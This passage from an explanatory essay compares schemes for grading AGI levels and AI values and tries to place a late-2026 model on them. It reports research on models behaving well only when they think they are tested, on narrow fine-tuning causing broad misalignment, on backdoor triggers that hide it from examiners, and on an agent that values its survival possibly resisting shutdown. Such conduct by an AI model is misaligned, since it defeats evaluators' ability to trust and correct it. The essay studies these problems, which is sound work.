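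Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues inferred models' levels from how developers had built them rather than from tests of how they behaved. They put the Llama, Qwen and InternLM models of the time at the first level, and OpenAI's o1-preview at the second because its reasoning included a preliminary check against safety policies. They left validation of the framework to future work.

One problem with the 45-degree line is that it depends on the units of measurement. Suppose one version of a model scores 40 on both a capability test and a safety test, and the next version scores 60 on both. The model's progress is then at exactly 45 degrees. If the same two versions score 20 and 30 on a harder safety test, the angle falls to about 27 degrees. Without a common unit, developers can take the law as a reminder not to neglect safety, but they can't use it to measure how far safety lags behind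 capability.

Shanghai AI Lab later measured both axes in *SafeWork-R1* (2025), which describes a model trained in stages from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with separate checkers to judge safety, values and knowledge. The laboratory plotted safety against capability at each stage, and both scores rose. The final model improved on the original by an average of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on seven general tests. Plotted on equal axes, these gains would make an angle of about 74 degrees. This is steeper than the law's 45 degrees, but a developer would want that for a model that started below the line.

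The experiment is good evidence that developers can sometimes make a model safer without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence about good values, because Shanghai AI Lab uses "safety" for several things, including caution. In one example, the model answers a question about balance on a snowboard and adds warnings about protective gear and whether the location is legal. A thoughtful friend might add the same warnings, but so might an agent that had learned only that warnings earn points.

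Morris and colleagues at DeepMind also describe a second scale, which measures autonomy rather than trustworthiness. Its six levels are no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Higher AGI levels make more autonomy possible without requiring it, so a hospital could use a very capable system only as a consultant. The researchers assume that a system at the top level of autonomy behaves well without constant oversight and consults people when necessary. In DeepMind's scheme, good conduct therefore counts towards how much a system may do alone.

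BIGAI could object that a separate scale for values is easy to ignore. A company that announces AGI will quote its capability level and may never mention its values level. A single level that includes values makes this omission harder, because the company can't claim the top rank without good values. Users and regulators could get much of the same protection from two scales by requiring a minimum on each. A hospital might accept only pharmacy agents that reach level 4 for both ability and trust. The harmful agent would fail, and the hospital would still know how dangerous it was.

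## Can a system's values be graded as its abilities are?

So far, researchers can measure how often an AI system behaves well in particular conditions, but they can't reliably turn those measurements into levels, mainly because good behaviour is easier to fake than ability. A system can't solve a mathematics problem that is beyond it, though it can fail a test on purpose. But a system with bad values can pass a test of values by behaving well whenever it thinks someone is grading it.

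### The cup at the edge of the table

Peng and colleagues would infer that an agent values safety if it moves a cup away from the edge of a table without being told to. They would also look at how it carries out the task it has set itself.

But an agent might move the cup for several reasons. It may want to prevent accidents. It may have picked up a habit from training scenes in which cups stand in the middle of tables. Or it may have worked out that the examiner probably wants it to notice a cup so close to the edge. A single test can't distinguish these explanations, but varying the scene might. The predictions below are illustrations, not results.

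| Why the agent moves the cup | An empty plastic cup | A heavy vase on an unsteady shelf | The original cup, when the agent thinks nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values safety | Probably leaves it | Secures it | Moves it |
| It has a habit of centring cups | Moves it | Leaves it | Moves it |
| It guesses what the examiner wants | Probably moves it | Secures it | May leave it |

The last column is the hardest to test, because the examiner has to know what the agent believes.

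An agent may break an unstated social rule because it hasn't noticed an object that matters, such as a cup it should have moved. When Zhao and colleagues described the relevant objects to Gemini 3 Pro in BIGAI's NormAct benchmark, it followed the rule in 67.1% of trials, up from 21.6%, so most of its original failures probably came from not noticing what mattered.

Some of the remaining failures seem to be more about priorities. When Zhao and colleagues told three models the exact rule, the models failed to work it out in 12.5% of trials, down from 47.3%. But they sacrificed the rule for the goal, or the goal for the rule, in 21.9% of trials, up from 6.8%. A score for values should depend mainly on this second kind of failure, but a simple count of broken rules mixes the two.

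### What BIGAI has published

BIGAI now describes a value test that covers orientation, stability and regulation, using its own dataset. Orientation presumably means which values guide an agent, and stability whether those values hold when the situation changes. The website gives no scores for these. BIGAI also uses *ValueBench* (2024), which draws on psychological questionnaires and tested six language models. A questionnaire result does not depend on how well a system moves or sees, but it tests only what a model says.

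BIGAI's most relevant published experiment is in *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent called ValuePlanner a "persona", a set of weights for seven values such as achievement, pleasure and looking after the home. The agent then acted in a simulated home without being assigned a task. A language model read the record of its actions and tried to infer the order of the weights. The researchers scored the inferred order from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (fully correct).

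ValuePlanner averaged 0.80 over ten scenarios. The measure weights some values more than others, but on the unweighted version a score of 0.81 would mean that only 2 of the 21 possible pairs of values were in the wrong order. People who studied ValuePlanner's behaviour also identified its priorities better than chance. This is a good check on the cup method because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. It shows that uninstructed behaviour can reveal something about an agent's values.

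The experiment also shows how ability and circumstances can distort a grade. The simplest agent, which planned only one step at a time, scored 0.81 for agreement, slightly more than ValuePlanner, but achieved less than half as much by the standards of its own persona (7.6 points against 17.1). Grading an agent's values by how much good it did would therefore partly mean grading its planning. In another trial, a persona that prized achievement slept first when it started exhausted. Someone who saw only that trial might have concluded that it cared little about achievement.

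The simulated home had no other people in it, so Zhang and colleagues left out power, tradition and concern for the wider world, and merged care for others with following rules. The Tong Test's upper levels, which cover social and group values, would need a setting with more people. The experimenters also gave ValuePlanner its values, so those values were more like a general instruction than something it had learned. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same BIGAI researchers, found that people's values influence the tasks they invent for themselves. GPT-4o did not show the same pattern, even when the researchers told it which values to reflect.

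### Do models have preferences of their own?

A model must have fairly consistent preferences before anyone can grade them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². In their statistical model, the probability of choosing x over y is

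P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility 1 point higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. When these utilities predict most of a model's choices, the model has something close to a single ranking of outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

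Consistent preferences can still be bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Utilities from different models also have no common unit, because adding 5 to every μ, or doubling every μ and σ, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A utility of 3 for human safety therefore means nothing by itself, and nobody can use it to rank one model above another.

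Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices more realistic by having 20 models start on the tasks they picked. On a set of everyday questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. On workplace tasks, after excluding models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed, they found a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily have been due to chance.

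They also found that all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Their estimates imply that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. An ordinary honesty test would miss this, because a model that avoids these questions when it has a choice could still truthfully answer every question it is asked.

Even a consistent preference may have little influence on a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. They told each model that winning a competition would fund an outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. The models' preferences were very consistent, and utilities fitted to their choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But judges who didn't know which outcome had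 been promised preferred the work done for the favoured outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plain appeal to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons.

Harmful causes did affect the models' choices. The models chose work that would fund a harmful cause in only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no named cause. A value or a learned habit could explain this result equally well, because Zhou and Ackerman used causes that the models' training had probably taught them to reject.

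### Moral answers and moral conduct

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which suggests a way to test for more than good answers. An examiner could change a morally relevant fact, such as a patient's need, and an irrelevant one, such as the order of the names, and check that only the first change affects the decision. Having learned the approved answer to the original case would give a model little advantage on this test.

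Most of the evidence addresses a simpler question, whether models do what they say is right. In Dong, Feng and colleagues' *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), models showed different priorities when answering multiple-choice questions about dilemmas than when acting as agents in the same dilemmas. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether agents that can buy travel consider animal welfare when the customer hasn't mentioned it. It also cites research in which good behaviour learned from ordinary chat training did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar settings.

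NormAct found one of the largest gaps, with models staying out of private rooms in only 0.7% of trials when nobody mentioned privacy and in 71.3% when the instructions stated the rule. This is better evidence about conduct than an essay on privacy would be, but it doesn't establish moral competence. A model could avoid the room because it respects the owner, or because it follows any rule in its instructions. Testing it with an equally explicit but pointless rule, such as never stepping on a blue rug, would help distinguish the two.

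### Narrow training with broad effects

Peng and colleagues define values as preferences that hold across tasks. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" support the idea that models have dispositions this broad. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Some answers recommended that people submit to AI. If the training had only taught the model to write insecure code, its answers to the unrelated questions should not have changed.

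An earlier account of the work, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent purpose of the code as well as from the code itself.

The change can be hard for an examiner to find. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions. A misaligned model may also still refuse direct requests for harmful help (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026), so it could get a good grade on a test made up of such requests.

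Asking more questions helps with only some of these problems. If a model gives a misaligned answer 20% of the time, an examiner who asks ten questions has about an 11% chance of seeing none, and one who asks 50 will almost certainly see several. But the 2025 experiments also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions and never see a misaligned answer.

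### Scores that follow ability

Researchers had reason to doubt such grades before these experiments. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety.

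The correlation makes a raw values score hard to interpret, even though it doesn't prove that those benchmarks measured only ability. Developers may also have trained their more capable models more carefully. If models that score 60 for ability usually score 70 for values, a 70 for one of those models adds nothing to what its ability score already predicted. Comparing the model with equally able ones would be more informative.

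Ability can also help a model recognise a test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models often know when they are being evaluated, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs of this awareness. Wang and colleagues think it did little damage to their own study, because a model has no obvious way to tell whether an examiner would prefer it to do 20 unit conversions or 40. The test with the cup at the edge of the table does have an obvious right answer, as do most tests of good values, which makes them especially vulnerable to this awareness.

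This weakens the case for treating stable behaviour as evidence of stable values. A model that recognises every version of a test as a test could behave perfectly in all of them and differently in ordinary use. Examiners can make tests more realistic or compare the results with records of ordinary use, but they can't assume that a more capable model will mistake a test for real use just because its predecessor did.

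### Would the levels be ordered, stable and comparable?

Levels of ability have a natural order when harder tasks build on easier ones. An agent that can make a tool can almost certainly press a button. BIGAI's value levels rise from survival to social and then group values, but an agent could have higher values without the lower ones. It could, for example, serve a group while ignoring a crying child. The lowest level is also a problem for a machine, since an agent that cared strongly about its own survival might resist attempts to switch it off.

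Agent-ValueBench gives some evidence that models don't acquire values in BIGAI's order. Dong and colleagues tested 14 models on conflicts between values and scored how well each model's actions fitted each value. On one set of basic human values, the models averaged 6.93 for security and 6.49 for universalism (concern for all people and for nature), but only 5.23 for benevolence (concern for the people close to them). On BIGAI's ladder, this would roughly mean doing well at the bottom and the top but worse in the middle. The scores come from different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect the tasks. The Tong Test would not show such a gap, because it records the highest level an agent reaches.

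The results also varied with the software used to run a model. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 to 8.48 when Dong and colleagues ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. By adding a "skill", a package of instructions, they also got GPT-5.4 to rank five moral values in exactly the order they had chosen. A grade for values therefore applies to a particular model with particular software and instructions, and an operator may be able to change it quickly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which surveyed 106 models, concluded that a single fixed set of numbers cannot accurately describe a model's values. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) found that changing one value can shift others.

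Comparing systems is difficult partly because averages hide their differences. On Agent-ValueBench's set of five moral values, all 14 models averaged between 5.94 and 6.27. But on respect for authority alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.09 and Grok 4.20 scored 7.80. Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the software can matter as much as changing the model. Their comparison exaggerates the software's effect, because it compares changes in single values with differences between averages, which are naturally smaller. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) finds that outdated or generic questions often measure only the values that models share, in which case the models all score too high to be ranked.

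Even without levels, an examiner can use these tests to decide when to withhold trust. Suppose an agent enters private bedrooms in 30 out of 100 trials after its owner has told it not to. A care home can reject it without knowing whether the cause was bad values, poor eyesight or a habit. If the agent stays out in all 100 trials, the care home can be fairly confident that it would fail less than 3% of the time in the same conditions, since an agent with a 3% failure rate would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once. But the care home can infer little from that figure about how the agent would behave if it could tell the trials from ordinary work.

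## Where do the schemes disagree about the same system?

The schemes seldom contradict one another, because hardly anyone has tested the same system on two of them. GPT-5 is the clearest exception. Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI with a well-educated adult, gave it 57%. BIGAI gave it an average of 21.54 out of 100 on household activities that children take up in their first six years. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the adult scale but 3.3 for understanding buttons on the children's scale. The scales have no common unit, so the 35-point gap means little by itself. But a test based on childhood is evidently not always easier for a machine than one based on adult life. The household tasks require finding and arranging things in a room, while the adult definition leaves out physical skills.

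The table compares the main schemes, with the ladders of DeepMind and OpenAI for reference.

| Scheme | What it ranks | Yardstick | Aggregation rule | Order of stages | Body | Values | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Performance and generality | Skilled adults | "Most" tasks, with no share given | True by definition | Not required | Left out | None; placements are judgements |
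| OpenAI | Kind of work | Human roles | None | A forecast | Not required | Left out | None published |
| Tong Test | Abilities and values | Child development | Highest level in each dimension, no overall rule | Harder tasks rank higher | Required, can be virtual | Graded | Run, but gives scores and no levels |
| Zhipu, 2024 | Abilities | Human abilities | None | Implied | Not required | Left out | None |
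| Zhipu, August 2026 | Work sold | A professional's standards | None | Strict | Not required | Left out | Thresholds without numbers |
| Alibaba | AI's role in relation to people | People's abilities | None | Strict | Last stage needs data from the physical world | Left out | None |
| Self-improvement levels | Control over improvement | Decisions people still make | None | Each level adds a kind of control | Not required | Left out | Papers sorted, no test for systems |
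| Survival Game | Failures before success | Trying every possibility | Lowest result | True by definition | Not required | Left out | Run in early 2025 |
| Human-abilities score | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | Equal-weight average | No stages | Excluded | Left out | Run on GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Modern Turing test | Money made | $1 million | Pass or fail | A stage before AGI | Not required | "Legally", since 2026 | No documented attempt |

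Only three of the schemes have tests that anyone has run on AI systems, and researchers wrote all three. The companies that published schemes decide for themselves when they have reached each stage.

### Placing Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks it first of 74 models in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, with 65 points on an index where the median is 40. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it so that software can check every step. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI",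 according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz himself finds it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

In the next table, "measured" would mean that someone had run the scheme's own test on Fable 5.2. "Inferred" means that other evidence fits the scheme's description, and "impossible" means that the evidence or the rule is missing.

| Scheme | Placement | Status | Reason |
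|---|---|---|---|
| Tong Test | None | Impossible | No household scores and no rule for an overall level |
| Zhipu, 2024 | Level 3, with part of Level 5 | Inferred | Acts as an agent and has solved open scientific problems, but self-learning is unproven |
| Zhipu, August 2026 | Co-work in software, no overall stage | Inferred | Engineers can review its work instead of redoing it |
| Alibaba | Second stage | Inferred | Pursues goals that people set |
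| Self-improvement levels | At least Level 1 | Inferred | AI carries out much of Anthropic's development work |
| Survival Game | None | Impossible | Nobody has published its distribution of failures |
| Human-abilities score | No total, but at most about 90% without extra software | Limit inferred, total impossible | The model takes in no sound |
| Modern Turing test | None | Impossible | No documented attempt |

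None of the eight placements is based on a measurement. Some measurements are missing because the model was less than a month old in early December, but four of the schemes have no test that anyone could run on it.

The nearest thing to a Tong Test result for Fable 5.2 is the score of a much older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is fifth on BIGAI's household ranking with an average of 20.52 and a zero for understanding buttons. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for Fable 5.2, so it would probably beat the older model, but its household score can't be calculated from progress on other tests.

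Fable 5.2's human-abilities score is limited to 90% because the model accepts only text and images and produces only text, while hearing carries 10 of the 100 points. GPT-5 earned six of those ten. Fable 5.2 can solve problems in black-hole physics, yet it could score six points lower on hearing than GPT-5, which was released more than a year earlier. Speech transcription software could recover some of the points if the examiner credited the model with it, but it would be little help in judging a melody.

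A system's score also depends on the settings used in the test. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to begin an answer at its highest setting, and the human-abilities score includes a test of simple reaction time. At a lower setting, Fable 5.2 would answer sooner but might reason less well. An examiner who picked the best setting for each question would therefore give it a higher total than one who kept to a single setting. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how much the model reasons. Aguilera Briones counts such conditions of "access and effort" among the hidden assumptions in most definitions of AGI.

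### What is a discovery worth?

The schemes would rate the black-hole results differently because they measure different things. Zhipu's 2024 ladder places investigating the laws of science at its top level. The results would add nothing to the human-abilities score, which tests the science that educated people commonly know. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* objects to comparing AI with humans for a related reason, that the comparison no longer applies once AI surpasses people at a task. Its Survival Game avoids that limit, but scoring the results would require the number of failed attempts before the two solutions. The results would not count in the Tong Test, where the agent would still have to tidy the room.

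They also call into question the order of Zhipu's 2024 levels. Fable 5.2 has done some of what Level 5 describes, but there is no clear evidence that it teaches itself, which is Level 4. Zhipu could reply that two problems are too few for Level 5, and its description of the level is vague enough to allow this. The August 2026 ladder avoids the difficulty by leaving science out of its stages. It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 reaches the last stage of that ladder, which requires a model to judge whether its own output is correct. The Fermat formalisation is weak evidence of this ability because proof-checking software was used to verify the proof.

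Wu's two requirements for Alibaba's third stage, in which AI surpasses people, are self-learning and raw data from the physical world. There is no clear evidence that Fable 5.2 meets them. Its black-hole results solved problems that physicists had left open, but they hardly test the second requirement, because theoretical physics is close to mathematics, which Wu exempted.

### Fast improvement under human direction

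The self-improvement levels produce a different kind of disagreement. The evaluation group METR spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI added about 0.7 of a year's progress to the latest year, and other causes about 0.2. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

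Duan and colleagues' ladder ranks control, so none of this speed counts on it. An expert told Der Spiegel (2026) in the summer that people still decide which part of the code the AI should work on, which fits Level 1. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Fable 5.1, rated that model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Fable 5.2 may have more control over its successor's development than Level 1 describes, but outsiders would need a record of the decisions to know.

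They are unlikely to get one soon. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the exercise and points out that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. METR took no payment, although it used free tokens from Anthropic. Its estimate is still the best outside evidence of the speed, but it can't settle the level.

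A low level for AI control, such as Level 1, doesn't mean that a developer is far from its own warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has acknowledged that its threshold for automated research is hard to apply, according to The Rundown AI.

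To support a claim to the top self-improvement level, researchers need to compare an earlier and a later improvement procedure from the same starting point with the same budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison. Only 22% of the 90 evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process, which means that many of the reported gains could have come from one lucky run. Some of the papers that Duan and colleagues sorted into Level 5 probably have the same weakness.

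### What most of the schemes leave out

Most of the schemes ignore cost, so they would give Fable 5.2 the same level as a model that did the same work for a dollar. Fable 5.2 is the most expensive of the 73 models whose costs Artificial Analysis compares, and an average task on the Artificial Analysis index costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes. The Survival Game comes closest to including cost, because a system that fails less often usually uses less computing power, but it counts attempts regardless of what each one costs. A small model that fails 50 times at 10 cents an attempt and then succeeds costs $5.10, provided something can check its answers. Fable 5.2 would cost about five times as much even if it succeeded on its first attempt. Testing it this way would also be expensive, since a hundred attempts at one problem would cost about $2,650 and take three days if run one after another.

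Suleyman's test covers business expenses, though perhaps not tokens, and the self-improvement levels take budgets into account only at the top.

Zhipu's 2026 ladder and Suleyman's test both involve long tasks, but neither specifies an acceptable failure rate. The 30-hour formalisation is impressive, but one finished run doesn't show how often similar runs would fail. METR's estimate has a narrower gap. It covers well-specified tasks, while a job that lasts weeks usually includes some decisions that nobody specified.

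**Groups of agents.** No scheme in the first table has a rule for ranking a group of agents. OpenAI's last level, Organizations, could apply to one system or ten thousand, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's trust scale covers cooperation with other AI systems but has no test for it. A single agent's level is a poor guide to the level of a group, because copies of the same model may all miss the same mistake. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy stayed the same.

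**Harm.** Only the Tong Test grades values, and only the recent wording of Suleyman's test rules out illegal conduct. Developers publish judgements about harm that would matter to anyone using a level to decide what to allow. Anthropic's System Card for Fable 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither judgement would change the model's place on any of the capability ladders.

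Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the schemes may also disagree about whether both belong at the same level. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos instead. DeepMind's ladder should give both the same level, because it ranks a system's potential. Zhipu's 2026 ladder ranks the work a customer receives, so a security company might get work at the Co-work level from Mythos and refusals from Fable.

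### Who uses the schemes, and for what?

Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who can verify the result and who may revise it. A definition from an interested party can still be sound, but it is less suitable as a public standard, like a safety rule written by the company it regulates.

Beijing's test standard, which grew out of the Tong Test, is the only one of these schemes with official status. Any laboratory can follow its procedure, but its independence is limited because some of the companies that helped BIGAI draft it could later submit their own systems. It has no pass mark, so it can't yet exclude any product.

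Zhipu's August 2026 ladder and Alibaba's stages help the companies explain their spending and future sales to investors and customers. Each company wrote its own stages, gains from reaching them and can revise them, so investors should look to revenue, prices and outside tests for evidence of progress.

The self-improvement levels and the Survival Game are mainly research agendas. The levels encourage work on improvement that AI directs itself, while the Survival Game encourages work on systems that find answers without endless trial and error. The Survival Game's developers also use their results to argue that people must supervise current AI. The human-abilities score highlights particular weaknesses, especially memory. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation. A labour minister who waited for a score of 100% before planning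 for job losses would be misusing it, because an AI could replace many bookkeepers even if it lost points for being unable to hear a rhythm.

Suleyman meant his test partly as a warning to the public and policymakers. The lack of a documented attempt is a serious defect for that purpose, because the first public evidence of a pass might come from someone who had already deployed the agent and made the money.
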